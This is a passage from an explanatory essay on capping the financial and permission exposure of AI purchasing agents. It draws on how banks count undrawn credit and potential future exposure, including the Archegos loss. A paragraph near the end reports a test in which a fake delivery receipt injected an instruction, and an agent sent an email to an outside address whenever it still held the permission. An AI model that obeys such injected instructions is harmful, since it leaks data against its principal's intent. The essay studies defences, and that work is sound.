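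They also prove that no protocol can guarantee a firm cap on a shared budget while letting each agent spend from it without asking. Suppose one payment remains and two agents lose contact with each other. If each can spend it without asking, both might, which would exceed the cap. The company can either divide the budget in advance or make agents wait for a central ledger.

The tests were small but designed to provoke failures. Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 reachable states of a model with two units of budget and two agents, and found no violation. They then ran a prototype through ten sequences of events, killing its processes nine times at moments likely to cause errors. Spending stayed within the budget in all ten sequences. When they restored the timeout refund, the checks detected the overspending. The tests involved no language model or real payment company, and the prototype did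 not move budget between separate databases.

The gateway assumption is the hardest to meet in ordinary commerce. Many suppliers may have no way to certify that an order never happened. If a service provides receipts but no such certificate, the budget for an action with an unknown outcome may stay locked forever. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can still be consistent, but it can't establish what the principal owes.

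### The four contracts at their full amounts

For the purchasing agent, the protected action would be signing the contract. That action's maximum cost would be everything the company might pay over the contract's life, not only the first $900 of the subscription.

Zhu and Wang's ledger also needs an addition. It tracks permission to spend, so committed budget never comes back. An exposure budget covers only what the company still owes, and each payment reduces that. A receipt for the signature should therefore keep the charge in place, while later evidence of payment or release should reduce it. After the first month's payment, the four contracts look like this:

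| | Full amount | What reduces the charge |
|---|---|---|
| A: subscription | $31,500 | Each confirmed payment of $900 |
| B: retainer | $40,000 | Payment of the contractor's bills, or cancellation and a final bill |
| C: guarantee | $50,000 | Expiry with no claim outstanding, or a release from the customer |
| D: order for 10,000 units | No maximum | A cap on the price, then delivery and payment |

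The subscription is straightforward. The guarantee is like the rented aircraft in that the company may never have to pay, but GAO's current rule would still count all $50,000.

The retainer is more debatable because the company can cancel at any time, and someone applying GAO's test could argue that the company therefore controls the amount. But the contractor decides how much to bill until somebody cancels, so the charge under full counting is $40,000. If the company cancels after the contractor has done $6,000 of unbilled work, the charge should fall to $6,000 and reach zero only when the company has paid the final bill.

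The order for 10,000 units can't go through as written. Zhu and Wang's protocol does not support an action without an enforceable maximum, and GAO would treat the contract as an unlimited liability. A price cap could solve this, as in the commission's Washington lease, which tied part of the rent to consumer prices but capped each year's total. If the agent negotiates a maximum price of $3 a unit, the order counts as $30,000. If the price on delivery is $2.40, the company pays $24,000 and the other $6,000 of budget is freed immediately.

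With the cap, the four contracts come to

$31,500 + $40,000 + $50,000 + $30,000 = $151,500.

That is $10,000 more than the earlier total of $141,500, which used today's price of $2. Under a budget of $100,000, the agent could sign the subscription, which counts as $32,400 before the first payment, and then the retainer. The remaining $27,600 would be too little for the guarantee or the capped order, so the agent would have to ask for a larger budget to sign either. The same budget would stop the series of $4,900 contracts after the twentieth, at $98,000. It would also allow only three of the $900 subscriptions, while a monthly payment cap of $5,000 allows five.

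Commitments with no monetary value can have their own budgets. Zhu and Wang allow separate units for things such as disclosures of data, and the software may not exchange one unit for another without specific authorisation. For example, a company could let its agent give two outside accounts access to its files, and the agent could not use unspent money to add a third. None of this helps with commitments that nobody recorded, such as a promise in an email.

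### The work that full counting blocks

The main objection to full counting is that it locks up budget for payments that will never happen, which stops the agent from doing useful work. Khan's default method of reserving money for calls to a language model sets aside four to six times what the calls end up costing. At six times, a company that spends $500 a day would have to reserve $3,000. A method that learns from earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the cost. Counting tokens exactly brought it close to the true cost, but added one to two seconds per request. Those reservations last for one session, whereas a guarantee may tie up $50,000 for years.

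Dividing the budget makes this worse. The fifty simulated purchasing agents shared a tolerance of $250,000, or $5,000 each if the company splits it equally. An agent that needed to place a $20,000 order could not do so, even if the other 49 were idle. The agents could transfer unused budget among themselves, but only while they could communicate.

In experiments, agents did somewhat less useful work under restrictions, but no experiment isolated the effect of counting commitments at their full amount. In Muruaga's tests, agents scored 8.6 percentage points lower on legitimate tasks in one setting and 13.9 points lower in another, with all the security checks running together. Ye and Tan's coding agents solved 52.9% of problems with a budget and 60.0% without one. That difference could be due to chance, and the agents with a budget used 90% fewer tokens.

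Defenders of full counting reply that it needs no probabilities. Anyone can read $50,000 in the guarantee, and an agent that is eager to finish its task can't reduce the charge by arguing that the customer is friendly. The total is also safe however the claims coincide. If the loss L_i on each contract can't exceed its maximum M_i, then

Σ L_i ≤ Σ M_i ≤ budget,

whether the claims arrive years apart or all on one bad day. Anyone who wants to charge less than the full amount has to estimate how likely the claims are and how many could arrive together. Full counting also gives the agent a reason to negotiate caps, because it can't sign without them.

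This reply is strong when the budget equals what the company can afford to lose. It is weaker when the company has many commitments that rarely cost anything. Suppose the company can afford to lose $200,000 and wants to give twenty customers a $50,000 guarantee each, with a 2% chance that any one of them claims. The average cost would be $20,000, but counting the guarantees in full would use $1 million of the budget, so only four would be allowed. If the company raised the budget to $1 million, the agent could instead place $1 million of orders that are certain to fall due, because guarantees and firm orders count the same. A separate $1 million budget for guarantees would prevent that, but to choose that figure when it can afford to lose only $200,000, the company has to estimate how many customers will claim.

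## How banks convert undrawn commitments into exposure

Banks have long had to estimate how many customers will draw on the credit they have been promised. A manufacturer with a $1 million credit line may leave most of it unused for years while business is good. If its sales collapse and other lenders turn it away, it will probably draw whatever is left, as many companies did in March 2020. The bank then has to lend more to a borrower that has just become less likely to repay, on terms agreed in better times. The bank is therefore exposed to losses on the unused credit even before the manufacturer draws it.

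Banks estimate that amount with a short formula:

exposure at default = drawn amount + CCF × undrawn amount.

*Exposure at default* is what the borrower would owe at the moment it failed to repay. The credit conversion factor (CCF) is the percentage of the undrawn amount that counts as already lent. If the manufacturer has drawn $400,000 and has $600,000 undrawn, and the CCF is 40%, the exposure is $400,000 + 0.4 × $600,000 = $640,000.

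The bank uses this figure to calculate the capital it needs. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The bank multiplies the exposure by a risk weight, which depends on the type of borrower, and needs capital of at least 8% of the result. With a risk weight of 100%, that is $51,200, of which $19,200 is for the undrawn part. Holding $19,200 against a promise that could cost $600,000 makes sense only because the bank has many other borrowers, most of whom will repay.

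### The standard percentages

Most CCFs come from a fixed list. The international version is in the Basel Committee's *CRE20 Standardised approach*, a chapter of the standards that national regulators turn into law. Its main categories are:

| CCF | Type of promise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Guarantees of debt, and loans that the customer is certain to draw | A promise to repay a lender if the borrower doesn't |
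| 50% | Promises tied to a particular transaction | A performance bond, a bid bond or a warranty |
| 40% | Ordinary commitments, whatever their length | The unused part of a company's credit line |
| 20% | Letters of credit for trade in goods, lasting under a year | A promise to pay an exporter who presents the shipping documents |
| 10% | Commitments that the bank can cancel at any time without notice | An unused overdraft |

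A guarantee of a customer's debt has a CCF of 100%, even though most such customers repay and the bank never pays anything. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, explains why in its *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the allocation of off-balance sheet items* (2025). A CCF measures how much of the promise the bank will have paid out *if the customer defaults*, and that default is what triggers the guarantee. The bank accounts for the chance of default separately, through the risk weight.

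A performance bond gets a CCF of 50% because the bank pays only if the customer both fails to meet an obligation and doesn't pay for that failure. In the EBA's example, a bank promises to compensate a property owner if a tenant returns the property in a bad state and doesn't pay for the damage. The CCF is 50% while the tenant lives there, because the tenant could go bankrupt and still leave the property in good condition. If the tenant returns the property damaged, the CCF rises to 100%, because the bank will now have to pay if the tenant can't. The CCF can therefore rise during the life of a bond without any new agreement.

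Regulators also differ on when a commitment begins. Under the Basel definition, it begins when the client accepts the bank's offer, while EU law counts it from the offer. Because the client can still say no, the EBA lets the bank apply a 40% conversion factor to an unaccepted offer, even if the client would have to draw the whole loan after accepting. Similarly, an agent could send a binding order to three suppliers to see who answers first. If all three accept, the company has bought the goods three times, and a budget that counts only signed contracts would not have included any of the orders before they were accepted.

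### When a right to cancel is worth something

Credit lines that a bank could cancel at will used to have a CCF of 0%, so a bank needed no capital under this formula for the unused part of its overdrafts, however many it granted. The final part of the Basel III reforms, which the committee agreed in December 2017, raised that CCF to 10% and set a single rate of 40% for ordinary commitments. The rate for ordinary commitments had been 50% for lines longer than a year and 20% for shorter ones, which gave banks a reason to write 364-day lines.

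A factor of zero makes sense if the bank always notices that a borrower is in trouble and cancels before the borrower draws, but a clause in the contract can't guarantee that. The EBA says a bank may be held back by its risk-management processes, commercial considerations, its reputation and the risk of litigation. A bank that reviews an account once a year may find out too late. Even if it notices in time, it may hesitate because cancelling could push a long-standing customer into bankruptcy and frighten other customers.

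The Basel Committee therefore asks national supervisors to examine what might stop banks from cancelling in practice, and to consider a factor above 10% where they find a problem. The EBA leaves banks to decide how to assess the four constraints. The change also makes the treatment consistent with the leverage ratio, a cruder capital test that ignores how risky each borrower is. Cancellable lines already counted at 10% in the leverage ratio, according to *Implementing Basel 3 final (EU, UK and US)* (2026), a comparison of the three sets of rules by the law firm Clifford Chance.

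The EU's new rules have applied since 1 January 2025, but cancellable lines still count as zero until the end of 2029. Their factor then rises to 2.5% in 2030, 5% in 2031, 7.5% in 2032 and 10% from 2033. The UK's rules take effect on 1 January 2027. US regulators published a proposal in March 2026 with the same 10% and 40% factors, but had not set a start date by June. The proposal would also treat some arrangements as cancellable commitments even though the bank has no obligation to lend under them.

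The EU exempts some arrangements with companies altogether. To qualify, an arrangement must carry no fee for the bank, require the client to apply for each drawing, and give the bank full authority over whether to pay it out. The bank must also be able to check the client's creditworthiness immediately before each decision, and must monitor the client continuously. This is a much stronger protection than a right to cancel, because no money leaves if nobody at the bank acts, so the bank doesn't need to notice a problem in time.

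### Estimating a factor from borrowers who defaulted

A bank can also estimate its own CCFs if its supervisor allows it, as Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA consults on draft guidelines on credit conversion factor estimation* (2025) explains. The bank looks up borrowers who defaulted in the past and picks a date before each default, commonly twelve months earlier. It then works out how much of the unused credit each of them went on to draw:

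realised CCF = (balance at default − balance at the earlier date) ÷ (credit limit − balance at the earlier date).

Borrowers who never defaulted are left out of the sample, because the bank wants to know what it would be owed in a default. The calculation is simple, but the results can be erratic. Here are four invented borrowers, each with a limit of $100,000:

| Borrower | Owed a year before default | Owed at default | Realised CCF |
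|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $85,000 | 75% |
| 2 | $70,000 | $76,000 | 20% |
| 3 | $50,000 | $40,000 | −20% |
| 4 | $98,000 | $104,000 | 300% |

The first three borrowers average 25%. The third borrower's result is negative because it repaid some of its debt before defaulting. EU law requires banks to treat negative results as zero, which raises the average to 32%. AFME (2025), a trade association for banks and other financial firms, called this requirement the most fundamental challenge in the new estimation rules. The fourth borrower had only $2,000 left to draw and exceeded its limit by a few thousand dollars, and including it raises the average to 99%. Dividing the four borrowers' total extra borrowing by their total unused credit, with no floor at zero, gives 33%.

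Results like the fourth are one point of dispute over the guidelines that the EBA proposed in July 2025. The European Banking Federation warned in its response, EBF (2025), that very early defaults and drawings after default could produce implausible estimates above 100%. It also objected to a fixed CCF of 100% or more, which it thought would be too harsh on retail portfolios with little data.

Regulators have narrowed the use of such estimates. The general reason, according to a recital to the EU's banking regulation on EUR-Lex, is that an analysis after the 2008–2009 financial crisis found that banks' internal models tended to underestimate risk. The models also produced lower capital requirements, on average, than the standard method did for the same exposures. Banks have a reason to prefer low estimates, since a lower estimate means they need less capital. A team that wants its agent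 to keep signing contracts would have a similar reason to prefer low charges.

Under the Basel Committee's *CRE32 IRB approach*, banks may now estimate CCFs only for revolving credit, where the borrower can draw, repay and draw again, and only if the standard factor is below 100%. For most borrowers, the undrawn part must count for at least half of what the standard factor would give. The manufacturer's unused $600,000 would therefore count for at least $120,000, whatever the bank's model produced. The EU and UK allow estimates for corporate lending only on some revolving lines to smaller companies and some specialised lending, and the US proposal doesn't allow them at all.

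### Capital, cash and hard limits

The percentage that a bank applies to an undrawn line depends on which risk it is measuring. Credit conversion factors (CCFs) help determine how much capital the bank needs to survive losses over time. The bank also has to consider whether it would have enough cash if customers drew heavily this month, and whether the failure of one customer could cause the bank itself to fail.

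The Liquidity Coverage Ratio deals with cash. It requires a bank to hold enough assets that it can sell quickly to get through 30 days of stress. The BIS publishes the share of unused credit that banks must assume customers will draw in that time:

- 5% for households and small businesses;
- 10% for ordinary credit lines to larger non-financial companies;
- 30% for those companies' backup lines, which exist to repay debts that they can't refinance;
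- 40% for lines to other banks;
- 100% for lines to special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to hold particular assets.

National supervisors choose the rate for lines that a bank can cancel at will. They also choose rates for support that a bank has no contractual duty to give but might provide to protect its reputation, such as buying back its own debt.

A bank cannot count its own credit lines at other banks in this test, because those banks might be unable to pay or might decide that breaking their promise would do them less harm than keeping it. A cautious company could likewise prevent its agent from committing money that others have only promised to lend the company.

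A separate standard, the Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, caps a bank's total exposure to one customer, or to a group of customers likely to fail together, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital, the part best able to absorb losses. The cap is 15% for exposures between the largest global banks. The committee explains that capital requirements can't replace this cap because they assume a portfolio of infinitely many tiny loans, in which no single failure matters.

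Countries disagree about how an undrawn line counts towards the large-exposure limit. The Basel standard applies the usual CCFs, with a minimum of 10%, and the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Guidance Notes Large Exposure Framework for Bermuda Banks and Deposit Companies* (2024) follows it. The UK rule, in *Large Exposures (CRR)* from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, counts off-balance-sheet items "without applying the risk weights or degrees of risk". According to Clifford Chance's comparison, CCFs do not apply to large-exposure limits in the EU or the UK, or to the corresponding US limits.

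For an unused $10 million credit line to a large manufacturer, the four calculations give:

| Purpose | Amount counted |
|---|---|
| Capital | $4 million |
| Cash needed within 30 days | $1 million |
| Limit on one customer, Basel standard | $4 million |
| Limit on one customer, EU and UK rules | $10 million |

The difference between the last two rows matters most for an agent, because an exposure budget is a limit. Under the Basel limit, a bank with $100 million of Tier 1 capital may have up to $25 million at stake with one customer. At a CCF of 40%, it could promise that customer a $62.5 million credit line and be exactly at the limit. If the customer drew the whole line, the bank would have $62.5 million at stake and would have broken the limit without making any new decision. With a cancellable line at 10%, the promise could be $250 million, two and a half times the bank's Tier 1 capital.

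Counting undrawn commitments only in part is hard to reconcile with the Basel standard's aim that the *maximum possible* loss from one customer's failure should not endanger the bank. Using the same credit conversion factors (CCFs) everywhere is simpler for banks, but it lets customers push a bank over its limit by drawing on their commitments. The EU and UK approach prevents this by counting commitments in full.

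Cancellable lines are an exception if the contract lets the customer draw only when the draw wouldn't take the bank over its limit. The contract itself then keeps the total within the limit. But like the clause that GAO rejected for federal agencies, it may leave the customer with an empty promise.

### The purchasing agent's contracts at bank percentages

The company in the running example has made promises that other people may call on, so it stands where the bank stands. Its subscription is like a loan that the customer is certain to draw. The retainer is like a cancellable credit line, and the guarantee to its customer is like a performance bond. After the first subscription payment, the standard factors give:

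| | Full amount | CCF | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: subscription | $31,500 | 100% | $31,500 |
| B: retainer | $40,000 | 10% | $4,000 |
| C: guarantee | $50,000 | 50% | $25,000 |
| Total | $121,500 | | $60,500 |

If the company can't really cancel the retainer, the factor is 40%, which raises the charge to $16,000 and the total to $72,500. The total excludes the order for 10,000 units because its cost depends on a future price, and banks use a different method for commitments of that kind.

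A $100,000 budget had no room for the guarantee when commitments were counted in full. With CCFs, all three contracts fit and leave $39,500 for other work. But the company would owe $121,500 if the contractor and the customer both claimed the full amount. More contracts of the same kind would widen the gap between the counted amount and what the company could owe. If each retainer counts as $4,000, the agent could sign 25, and contractors could bill $1 million under them. If just three billed in full, the company would owe more than $100,000.

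The percentages themselves don't carry over well. A CCF describes what a borrower does on the way to default, but a contractor doesn't have to be in financial trouble to send an invoice. For most contractors, billing up to the cap may be the normal outcome. To calculate its own factor for retainers, a company would need to check how much of the cap the contractor billed on each of its past retainers.

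The comparison with banks is even weaker for the guarantee. A bank that issues a performance bond vouches for a customer's work, and can try to recover the money from that customer if it has to pay. The purchasing agent's company has guaranteed its own work, so if the work falls short, it pays and has nobody to recover the money from unless a subcontractor was at fault. The 50% factor reflects the bank's position, so there is little reason to expect it to be right for the company.

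How banks sort their promises is more useful. They ask who decides whether the money goes out and whether some other event has to happen first, and both questions also apply to a contract that an agent signs. The tenant example also suggests that the charge for the guarantee should rise to the full $50,000 as soon as the company learns that its work was defective, even if the customer hasn't yet made a claim.

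The test for cancellation also applies here. The company has the right to cancel the retainer, but it may not check the contractor's invoices until they add up to most of the $40,000. It may also be reluctant to drop a contractor halfway through a project. Whether B should be counted at 10%, 40% or more depends on the company's habits, which the agent can't learn from the contract.

The company could avoid the question by copying the EU's exemption. If the contractor needed approval for each job, and the company were free to refuse, the retainer would commit the company only to work it had already approved. An approved $3,000 job would count as $3,000, and the other $37,000 would count as zero.

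### Unused permissions as undrawn credit

An agent often holds permissions that it isn't using, such as access to a customer database that it needed last week. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, compare these with undrawn credit. The two researchers, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, start from the formula banks use for expected loss: the probability of default, times the share of the exposure that the bank would lose, times the exposure at default. Their version for an agent is

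expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is everything an action could reach, such as records, accounts or money.

An agent may use only a small part of its access in ordinary work. Nagaraj and Lee therefore propose a *capability conversion factor*, which converts unused permissions into an amount of exposure, as a bank's credit conversion factor (CCF) does for undrawn credit. They expect the factor to be highest under stress, because an attacker who takes over an agent will look for permissions it doesn't normally use. In their simulation, an attack multiplies the blast radius by 2.5. They describe their parameters as illustrative and say that fitting the model to real data is still the central open problem.

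Suppose an agent is working on 200 customer records and has access to 10,000. With a conversion factor of 10%, the company would count 200 + 0.1 × 9,800 = 1,180 records as exposed. But an attacker in control of the agent could copy all 10,000, so a limit meant to contain that loss should probably use a factor of 100%. CCFs below 100% create the same problem in a limit on one borrower.

The company can at least measure the unused permissions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, count the permissions that an agent holds at each step of a task but doesn't need for that step, and add up the counts:

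total = Σ_t |A_t \ P_t|,

where A_t is the set of permissions the agent could use at step t and P_t is the set it needs. In their example, an agent has to read a file, change a setting and send a message, and each step needs one permission. If it holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded ones at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires at the end of its step, the total is zero.

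Yu and colleagues also tested a small language model on a simulated email task. After the agent had sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had expired. It completed its real task in every run. The test covered only one task and one model, and the experimenters specified in advance which permission each step needed. Ordinary software would have to work that out, and could withdraw a permission too early.

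Expiry makes the undrawn amount zero, so the company doesn't have to estimate a conversion factor. Expiry is much easier to arrange for permissions than for contracts, because the company can usually close an agent's access to its own database without asking anyone, while only the customer can release the company from the guarantee.

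## How banks estimate exposure that changes with market prices

Credit conversion factors work on promises with a known maximum, such as a credit limit, but the purchasing agent's order for 10,000 units has no known maximum. Banks have a similar problem with derivatives, whose payments depend on a market price such as an exchange rate or the price of oil. The two sides usually set a derivative's terms so that it is worth about nothing to either of them when they sign.

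The current value of a contract tied to market prices is a poor guide to what one side may owe later. Suppose a bank agrees to buy a million barrels of oil in a year at $70 a barrel, the going price for delivery on that date. The contract is worth nothing now. If oil costs $90 when the date arrives, the contract is worth $20 million to the bank, which would have to pay that much more to buy the oil elsewhere if the seller went bankrupt. If oil costs $50, the bank is overpaying by $20 million and would lose nothing if the seller went bankrupt.

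A bank's exposure on a contract is the contract's value to the bank when that value is positive, and zero otherwise. *Counterparty Risk FAQ* (2011) calls today's figure the current exposure. Potential future exposure (PFE) is an estimate for a later date. For example, the 95% PFE for next June is the amount that the exposure has a 5% chance of exceeding on that date.

### Simulating what the contracts could be worth

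Banks mostly calculate PFE by Monte Carlo simulation, according to the Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026). They generate a large number of random but plausible futures and count the outcomes:

1. The bank picks a series of future dates, often up to the end of its last contract, and generates thousands of possible paths for the prices that matter.
2. On each path, it works out what every contract would be worth on each date.
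3. It adds up the values of its contracts with the same counterparty (the other side of the contract), as far as the law lets it set them against each other.
4. It subtracts the collateral it would hold on that path, meaning cash or securities that it can keep if the counterparty fails.
5. It replaces any negative result with zero.
6. For each date, it takes the average over all the paths, which is the expected exposure, and a high quantile, usually the 95th or 99th percentile, which is the PFE.

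*Quantum Counterparty Credit Risk* (2026) writes the last two steps as

PFE(t, q) = Q_q[max(V(t), 0)],

where V(t) is the value of the contracts at time t and Q_q is the quantile, such as q = 95%.

The order of the steps affects the result. Here are five invented paths for a bank that has two contracts, X and Y, with the same counterparty. All figures are for one future date, in thousands of dollars.

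| Path | Value of X | Value of Y | Exposure without netting | Exposure with netting | With netting and 20 of collateral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −20 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| 3 | −30 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 80 | −10 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 0 | 39 | 27 | 13 |

The bank's average exposure is $39,000 if it replaces negative values with zero before adding X and Y, and $27,000 if it adds them first. Both are higher than $20,000, the average combined value of the two contracts, because the counterparty's failure on path 4 gives the bank no gain to offset its losses on the other paths. Five paths are far too few to estimate a quantile. With 10,000 paths, the 95% PFE would be the amount that the exposure exceeds on 500 of them.

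Repeating this for every date gives a curve. For a single purchase on a fixed date, the curve rises until delivery because the price has more time to move. For an interest rate swap, in which two parties exchange payments every few months for years, the curve typically rises and then falls as fewer payments remain. Banks often set a trading limit for each counterparty in terms of PFE (*Dimension-Reduced Cosine Expansions via Tensor Decomposition*, 2023).

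PFE is an estimate of how much the bank could lose if the counterparty defaulted. The bank has to judge the chance of default separately, because the simulation doesn't cover it.

Collateral would remove nearly all of the exposure if it arrived instantly. Under a typical agreement, the bank asks for more collateral once its exposure passes a threshold, so in principle it never has much more than the threshold at risk. But the counterparty takes time to pay, and if it doesn't pay, the bank needs time to end the contracts and replace them, while prices keep moving. *Pricing Financial Derivatives Subject to Counterparty Risk and Credit Value Adjustment* (2018) explains that this delay, the *margin period of risk*, is why collateralised contracts still carry exposure, and that a longer delay increases it. According to *Counterparty Trading Limits Revisited* (2017), exposure can also jump on payment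 dates if one side makes a scheduled payment and the other then fails to return the matching collateral.

### When contracts may offset each other

Netting reduced the average exposure in the example from $39,000 to $27,000, but the bank can rely on that reduction only if a court would enforce the netting. Otherwise, the people winding up a bankrupt counterparty could demand full payment on the contracts where the bank owes money, while the bank would have to wait with the other creditors for the money it is owed.

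The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* therefore lets a bank net contracts only if it has an agreement that turns them all into a single legal obligation, so that if either side fails, only the net sum is due. The bank also needs written legal opinions that the courts would accept the net sum as what is owed. These opinions must cover the law of the counterparty's home country, the law where any foreign branch involved is located, and the laws that govern the contracts and the netting agreement. The bank must keep checking whether those laws have changed.

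The bank's national supervisor must also be satisfied that the agreement would hold up legally, after consulting other supervisors if necessary. If any supervisor doubts that the agreement would hold up under the law of that supervisor's country, the bank can't use netting. The agreement also can't let one side pay a failed counterparty less than it owes, or nothing. If a contract doesn't meet the conditions, the bank must calculate its exposure on that contract separately.

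### The standard formula

Banks need permission to use their own simulations for capital requirements. The others use a formula that the committee introduced in the Basel Committee's *The standardised approach for measuring counterparty credit risk exposures* (2014). It replaced two older methods, which made no distinction between contracts with and without regular collateral payments and didn't fully reflect how far prices had moved in recent crises. The formula is

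exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + PFE),

where PFE = multiplier × add-on.

The *replacement cost* is what the bank would lose if the counterparty failed today. It equals V − C, the value of the contracts minus the collateral, or zero if that is negative. The factor of 1.4 comes from the committee's rules for banks with their own models. PFE has a slightly different meaning here, because the committee derived the add-on from a form of average exposure rather than a high quantile.

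For a simple contract, the add-on is the product of its size, a maturity factor, its direction and a percentage set by the committee. Take a version of the purchasing agent's order with a fixed price, in which a bank agrees to buy 10,000 units of a metal at $2 each in 90 days:

- *Size* is the current price times the number of units, or $20,000. For interest rate contracts, the bank also adjusts for length, because a small change in rates matters more over ten years than over one. In the Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, a ten-year swap on $10 million has an adjusted size of about $78.7 million.
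- *The maturity factor* is the square root of the remaining time in years, with a maximum of 1. For 90 days it is about 0.5. The square root appears because daily price changes partly cancel out, so it takes four times as long for the typical change to double.
- *Direction* is +1 if the contract gains value when the price rises and −1 if it gains when the price falls. This lets a purchase and a sale of the same metal cancel out. Options, which give one side a choice, get a number in between.
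- *The percentage* reflects how much the price tends to move. It is 0.5% for interest rates, 4% for currencies, 18% for most commodities, 32% for shares in a single company and 40% for electricity.

The add-on is therefore about $20,000 × 0.5 × 1 × 18% = $1,800.

If the two sides exchange collateral every day, the bank uses a maturity factor based on the margin period of risk. The Basel Committee sets a minimum period of ten business days, which gives a factor of 0.3 and an add-on of $1,080. The minimum is 20 days if the contracts would be hard to replace. The minimum doubles for two quarters if the bank has recently had more than two long disputes with the counterparty over collateral.

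Banks may not substitute their own estimates of how much prices move, which keeps the add-on simple but makes it crude.

The committee also restricts how far contracts can offset each other. Opposite positions in the same commodity cancel completely, and those in related commodities cancel partly. A contract on crude oil can't offset one on corn. Across the five broad classes of interest rates, currencies, credit, shares and commodities, the bank adds up the add-ons. Add-ons of $30,000 for interest rates and $40,000 for commodities total $70,000. If the two kinds of price moved independently, the combined figure would be √(30,000² + 40,000²) = $50,000. The committee requires the full sum, so the estimate doesn't depend on the markets staying independent.

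The multiplier reduces the add-on when the bank holds spare collateral or owes money on the contracts overall:

multiplier = min{1, 0.05 + 0.95 × exp[(V − C) ÷ (2 × 0.95 × add-on)]}.

In one of the committee's worked examples, a bank has three contracts worth $30,000, −$20,000 and $50,000, or $60,000 in total, and holds no collateral. If their add-on were $40,000, the multiplier would be 1 and the exposure would be

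1.4 × ($60,000 + $40,000) = $140,000.

Now suppose the contracts are worth −$40,000, so the bank owes its counterparty money. The replacement cost is zero, and the multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 × exp(−40 ÷ 76), or about 0.61. PFE is about $24,450, and the exposure is 1.4 × $24,450, or roughly $34,200. The bank would lose nothing if the counterparty defaulted today, but prices could move far enough for the counterparty to owe it money. The 0.05 in the formula keeps PFE from falling below 5% of the add-on, which is $2,000 here, however much the bank owes.

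### Credit Suisse and Archegos

In March 2021 the Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion on a client whose PFE had been far above its limit for much of the previous year. The client, Archegos, invested the fortune of the trader Bill Hwang. It bet on shares through swaps, under which the bank paid Archegos any gain in the shares' price and Archegos paid the bank any loss. The bank held collateral in case Archegos couldn't pay, but in 2019 it had agreed to cut this from an average of 20% of a swap's value to 7.5%.

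Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of the bank's directors published after the loss, describes how the bank exceeded its $20 million limit on potential future exposure (PFE) to Archegos, calculated at 95% confidence. PFE rose from zero on 20 March 2020 to $203 million three weeks later, and by 24 August it was $528 million, more than 26 times the limit.

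Two risk teams were responsible for keeping Archegos within its limit, and both knew about the breach. But the bank had changed its PFE model in January 2020, and some large increases in PFE had turned out to come from bad data or calculation errors. Staff usually responded to a high figure by starting a slow investigation or discounting it. The traders didn't check PFE before a trade and relied on one of the risk teams to deal with any breach. Knight Capital's limit had failed in much the same way, because it wasn't connected to the orders.

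The teams put more trust in a stress test, which estimated the loss if share prices fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. Archegos's estimated loss in July 2020 was $828 million, also well over the limit, which was $250 million for this test. The head of one team then asked to use a milder test, with falls of 20% and 30%, and the other team agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit.

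In early 2021 the bank lowered Archegos's credit rating but, in the same review, raised its limit for potential future exposure (PFE) to $50 million. The bank's guidelines allowed at most $10 million for a fund with the new rating. The new limit just covered the early January PFE of $46 million, but by 27 January PFE had reached $721 million. When a credit officer asked for about $1 billion in extra collateral, the head of the other team replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." The bank settled for $500 million.

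The prices of Archegos's largest holdings fell sharply in the week of 22 March. Archegos couldn't pay what its banks demanded, and Credit Suisse declared it in default on 26 March. Credit Suisse had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020. The BIS put the losses across all institutions at more than $10 billion.

The directors' report mainly blames the staff for not acting on the information they had. That seems right for August 2020, when PFE was 26 times the limit. But the model also failed. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, its PFE estimate was about $220,000. The extra collateral explains part of the fall. The report also suggests the model may have treated Archegos's large holdings in Chinese companies as if they moved like American share indices. And a 95% estimate leaves out the worst 5% of outcomes by design.

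Software that refused any trade above the limit would have stopped Archegos from adding to its positions in August, but would have allowed new trades on 5 March. The stress-test limit worked better, since Archegos exceeded it in almost every week from July 2020 until its default. This supports the advice in the Basel Committee's *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) to limit exposure with several different measures. *Counterparty Trading Limits Revisited* proposes replacing PFE in trading limits with a measure based on the average loss beyond the quantile.

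### A quantile for the purchasing agent's order

The same idea gives a figure for contract D, the order for 10,000 units, which would cost $20,000 at today's price of $2. Suppose that the price has a volatility of 30% a year, and that its logarithm is as likely to rise as to fall. Over 90 days, the standard deviation of the log price is

0.30 × √(90 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.149.

A normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of being more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the 95th percentile of the cost is

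$20,000 × exp(1.645 × 0.149) ≈ $25,600.

Charging this amount to the agent's exposure budget would use less of the budget than full counting with a negotiated price cap of $3, which uses $30,000. The agent also wouldn't need to negotiate a cap. In exchange, the company would accept a one in twenty chance that the order costs more than the charge, with no limit on how much more.

The result depends heavily on volatility. At 60% a year, the 95th percentile is about $32,600. The shape of the distribution matters even more for extreme prices. With 30% volatility, this model gives about a 0.3% chance that the price will exceed $3, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance that it will exceed $5. Real prices sometimes jump much further than such a model predicts. In March 2022, the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, an episode that the BIS lists alongside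 Archegos.

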